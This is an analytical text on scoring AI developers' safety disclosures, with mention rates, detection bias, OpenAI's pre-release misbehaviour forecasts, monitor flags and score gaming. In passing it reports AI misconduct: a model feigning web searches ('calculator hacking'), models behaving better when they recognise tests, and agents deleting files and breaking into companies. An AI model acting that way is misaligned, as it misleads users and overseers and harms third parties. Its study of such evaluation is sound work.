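Coders fill in a checklist of problems on the day a model is released. Once enough models have been in use for a year, the record keeper can use the checklist to calculate a base rate for each kind of problem, which is the share of models in which someone confirmed it.

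The false-warning rate looks harder to estimate because outsiders can seldom prove that a warning was false. But the checklist also shows how often the developer warns of anything, and the false-warning rate follows from that:

f = (overall warning rate − bm) ÷ (1 − b)

In the table, the developer warns in 25% of cases. Warnings about real problems account for 18 percentage points of this. The remaining 7 points are false warnings, and since 70% of cases have no problem, the false-warning rate is 10%. The keeper can calculate this rate without proving any single warning false, though errors in the other rates will carry over into it.

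Disputes about how to classify cases have a limited effect on the result. Developers had named the problem in five of the 13 cases classified so far, and counting their general warnings as naming it in the three most disputed cases would raise this to eight. The estimated mention rate would rise from 40% to 60%, and the probability that a problem exists when the developer hasn't mentioned it would fall from 22% to 16%. Neither the rate nor the probability is a sound estimate for the industry, because most of these cases entered the record by attracting attention.

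#### The effect of problems that nobody finds

A mention rate calculated from known problems is wrong if outsiders find mentioned and unmentioned problems at different rates. For example, a developer might have 100 real problems and have mentioned 60 of them. If outsiders find half of the mentioned problems and a fifth of the others, the record will contain 30 mentioned problems and 8 unmentioned ones. The mention rate will appear to be 79% instead of 60%, and a reader will conclude that the probability of a problem is 9% when the developer is silent, instead of 16%.

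This upward bias is likely when a warning shows outsiders where to look, or when some problems are so conspicuous that everyone finds them. The bias can also be downward, because journalists prefer surprises to confirmations, and users who read a warning may avoid the situation in which the fault would appear. If outsiders found a fifth of the mentioned problems and half of the unmentioned ones, the apparent mention rate would be 37.5%.

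Unseen problems also lower the estimated base rate. If outsiders find half of all real problems, a true base rate of 30% will look like 15%, and the estimated probability of a problem after silence will be 7% instead of 16%. A low probability after silence is therefore likely to be somewhat too low, unless someone has searched thoroughly for that kind of problem.

### Separate rates for separate kinds of claim

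A developer may be good at reporting some kinds of problem and bad at reporting others. For example, one that mentions 18 of 20 dangerous abilities but only six of 20 faults in its models' conduct has a combined mention rate of 60%. Assuming a base rate of 30% for both kinds, a reader who used the combined rate for everything would put the probability that an unmentioned problem exists at 16%. Using separate rates, the probability is 4.5% for dangerous abilities and 25% for faults in conduct.

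Differences like this can occur within one system card. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4's behaviour in extreme tests held up, while its reassurance about sycophancy in the same assessment did not. Different teams may write different parts of a card, and some problems are easier to test for than others. The keeper should therefore publish rates by kind of claim as well as by developer.

### OpenAI's scores for its own forecasts

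OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it rewrite replies in past conversations and running an automatic grader on the results. After a release, it can check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations and comparing the rates.

In the most thorough check so far, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 with the observed rates in about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. OpenAI filed its first predictions in a public registry before the release. It then improved the method and filed new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

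Under the ratio test with a cut-off of 3, 17 of the 20 forecasts count as accurate if treated as exact. OpenAI badly underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Extremist content was about 3.5 times as common as forecast, and encouragement of emotional dependence was about three times as common. Those two ratios are too close to the cut-off to classify.

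Applied to these results, the formula used for the mention rate would give the next forecast an 82% chance (18/22) of being within a factor of three. That figure is less certain than it looks because all 20 forecasts came from one method and one release, so a single fault in the simulation could make many of them wrong.

A simple method can reach this accuracy. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would have given estimates within a factor of three in 16 of the 20 categories. The simulation was closer in 11 categories but did no better overall on the study's main statistical score. Its strength was predicting large changes, which matter most in deciding whether to release a model.

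OpenAI's handling of its mistakes gives some reason to trust its figures. After seeing the results, the team discovered that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the simulation look better, and OpenAI corrected and disclosed it. Outsiders would have struggled to catch it because they do not have the conversations.

#### What the median error of 1.2 measures

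OpenAI got the median error of 1.2 in the GPT-5.6 card by simulating a model already in use, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts a new model's behaviour after users' conversations have changed. For actual forecasts, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The record should list OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecasts as unscored, because the company changed its simulation too much to validate them fairly. Improving the simulation is sensible, but a developer that changed it before every check would never have its forecasts scored. OpenAI could avoid this by running the old and new versions side by side for one release.

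#### What the forecasts leave out

The ChatGPT study covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, Codex, conversations with attachments and developers who use the API. The deleted home directories, the wiki posts and the break-ins all occurred outside this traffic. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method simulates only one reply at a time.

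In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 acts by GPT-6 Astra at severity level 3 or above, and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor thus flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol about once in every 740 tasks, although customers' tasks may differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the simulation. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol, which makes the improvement more credible.

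Outsiders can do a rougher version of the ChatGPT check. OpenAI repeated its forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent group could use this approach to look for large errors in a developer's own scores, though ChatGPT conversations may work less well for other companies' models.

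### Whether scoring punishes candour

A mention rate rises when a developer names a real problem and falls when the developer leaves one out. A record that counted only false statements would have a serious flaw, because the more a developer published, the more critics could prove wrong.

Developers that search hard for their own faults still risk looking worse for it. Suppose a developer that has mentioned 12 of 20 problems reviews its old logs and publishes six more that it had missed. Adding these to the total would reduce its mention rate from 60% to 46%, even though readers now know more. The record therefore counts a developer's own discoveries separately. Readers should still use those six as evidence of how many problems outsiders miss.

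A developer that gives a frank warning can still face bad headlines, lost customers or a lawsuit, whatever score the warning later gets in the record. Publishing accurate disclosures as prominently as failures would help a little, because a developer could point to warnings that proved useful. Requiring every developer to disclose the same things would help more, because a company would no longer stand out for admitting a common problem.

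### Writing to the score

Developers will probably change what they write once they know how others score it. Some of these changes would be good. If a company adds a true warning only to improve its score, customers can still act on the warning.

But a developer could also warn about almost everything. If it warned of 95% of real problems and 80% of problems that did not exist, its mention rate would be excellent, but a warning would raise the probability of a problem only from 30% to 34%. The keeper should therefore never publish a mention rate without the false-warning rate.

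A developer can also game the ratio test by understating its failure rate. If it measures 1 in 1,000, it could publish 1 in 2,500 and still count as accurate under a cut-off of 3. OpenAI's forecasting study used a score that removes this incentive. For each reply, the penalty is −log(p) if the misbehaviour occurs and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the forecast rate. If the true rate is 10%, the average penalty is 0.325 for a forecast of 10%, 0.346 for 5% and 0.362 for 20%. The true rate always gives the lowest average penalty, so a developer cannot expect to gain by adjusting its forecast.

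This score needs a count of outcomes under the same conditions as the forecast, and often only the developer has that count. For other claims, the keeper can publish the average ratio of true to stated rates as well as the class. A developer whose true rates are regularly 2.5 times its stated ones would then be easy to spot, even if every claim was classed as accurate.

Developers could also prepare their cards for the known checklist and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming. The keeper could do this by choosing a few extra checklist items for each release and keeping them secret until the card is out. Publishing a hash of these items beforehand would prove that nobody chose them afterwards.

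It would be harder to stop a developer from improving its record by making problems difficult to find. The developer could ban outside testing in its terms of use or refuse to give researchers access. Outsiders would then find few problems with its models, and readers might mistake this for good conduct. Each developer's scores should therefore come with a note on how much testing outsiders were able to do.

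### Old evidence about new models

A developer may release several models a year, and the people who wrote its last card may have left, so critics can reasonably doubt that mistakes in old cards are evidence about the next one.

OpenAI's data gives some evidence of how fast models change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Four changed by a factor of more than three, including extremist content, which became more than five times as common. The old rates were therefore useful as rough guides but did not reflect some important changes.

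However, the record mostly measures how a developer tests its models and decides what to publish. These practices may change more slowly than the models do, but they can also change suddenly. For example, OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment might raise the company's mention rate for misalignment. The record's keeper should mark the date of such a change and compare later cases with earlier ones, because a new policy alone doesn't show that disclosure has improved.

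One way to handle gradual change is to give older cases less weight. Suppose a developer mentioned eight of ten problems this year and four of ten last year. If last year's cases count half, the developer has the equivalent of ten mentions among 15 problems, and the estimated mention rate is 65% instead of 59%. This weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which widens the interval.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A mention rate should come with similar conditions. For example, a rate estimated from chatbots should carry much less weight once the developer starts selling agents that act on their own.

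### Rankings from small samples

Ranking developers by trustworthiness will often mislead people when the record is small. Suppose ten developers each mention 60% of their real problems, and outsiders find 20 problems at each. By chance alone, the best-looking developer would typically have mentioned about 77% of the problems found and the worst-looking about 43%, so a published ranking could look convincing even though all ten disclose at the same rate.

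The cases classified so far are far too few to rank the developers. OpenAI had mentioned the problem in two of five cases and Anthropic in three of six. With uniform priors, the chance that Anthropic's underlying mention rate is higher is only about 62%. That calculation also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent and that they are representative.

The keeper can reduce false differences between developers by estimating each developer's rate partly from the industry's. Suppose the industry average is 60% and the keeper counts it as 20 cases. A developer that mentioned 15 of 20 problems would get an estimate of 67.5% instead of 75%, and one that mentioned nine would get 52.5% instead of 45%. The industry average affects the estimate less as a developer's own cases accumulate. The right weight depends on how much developers actually differ, because if they differ greatly, a heavy weight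 would hide real failures.

This method also makes it more practical to estimate separate rates for each kind of claim, since the estimate for a developer with only three cases of one kind can draw on other developers' cases of that kind. The keeper should publish the intervals and list developers alphabetically until the data show, with a probability of perhaps 95%, that one developer is better than another.

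### Severity and the cost of being wrong

A simple mention rate treats every problem as equally important. Suppose two developers each mention 12 of 20 problems. One leaves out eight nuisances, and the other leaves out eight problems that cause lasting harm. Both score 60%, although the second is much more dangerous to rely on.

The keeper could give serious problems more weight. Suppose the remaining 12 problems at the first developer all cause lasting harm, and the remaining 12 at the second are all nuisances. If a lasting harm counts as ten nuisances, the first developer's weighted mention rate is 94% and the second's is 13%. But nothing in the data shows that ten is the right weight, and with heavy weights a few serious cases would determine most of the score. Publishing a separate rate for each step of the severity ladder is better, as it lets readers choose their own weights.

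Readers also differ in what they lose from a mistake. If a precaution fully prevents a loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the problem exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. Someone who can protect $10,000 worth of files with a $100 backup should do so at any probability above 1%. The backup is worth making even if a very reliable developer has not mentioned deletions, because the probability of deletions is then still 4.5%. A company that must spend $40,000 to delay a project and avoid a $100,000 loss needs a probability above 40%. It should go ahead if the developer is silent and delay if the developer gives a warning, provided that the developer's false-warning rate is low.

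Understating a risk therefore does the most harm to people who could easily have protected themselves, and overstating one does the most harm to people who give up something valuable because of the warning. Those harmed by an exaggerated biological risk include biologists whose legitimate questions a filter blocks. Too many false warnings also harm people who need the true ones, because those people learn to ignore warnings.

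Some people at risk from a model never chose to use it or read its system card. The owners of the German wiki and the companies that AI agents broke into had no chance to weigh a warning against the benefits. A regulator acting for such people has reason to worry more about understatement than a customer would. Any single trust score would have to use one fixed weighting of understatement against overstatement, so the keeper should report separately how often a developer understates problems and how often it overstates them.
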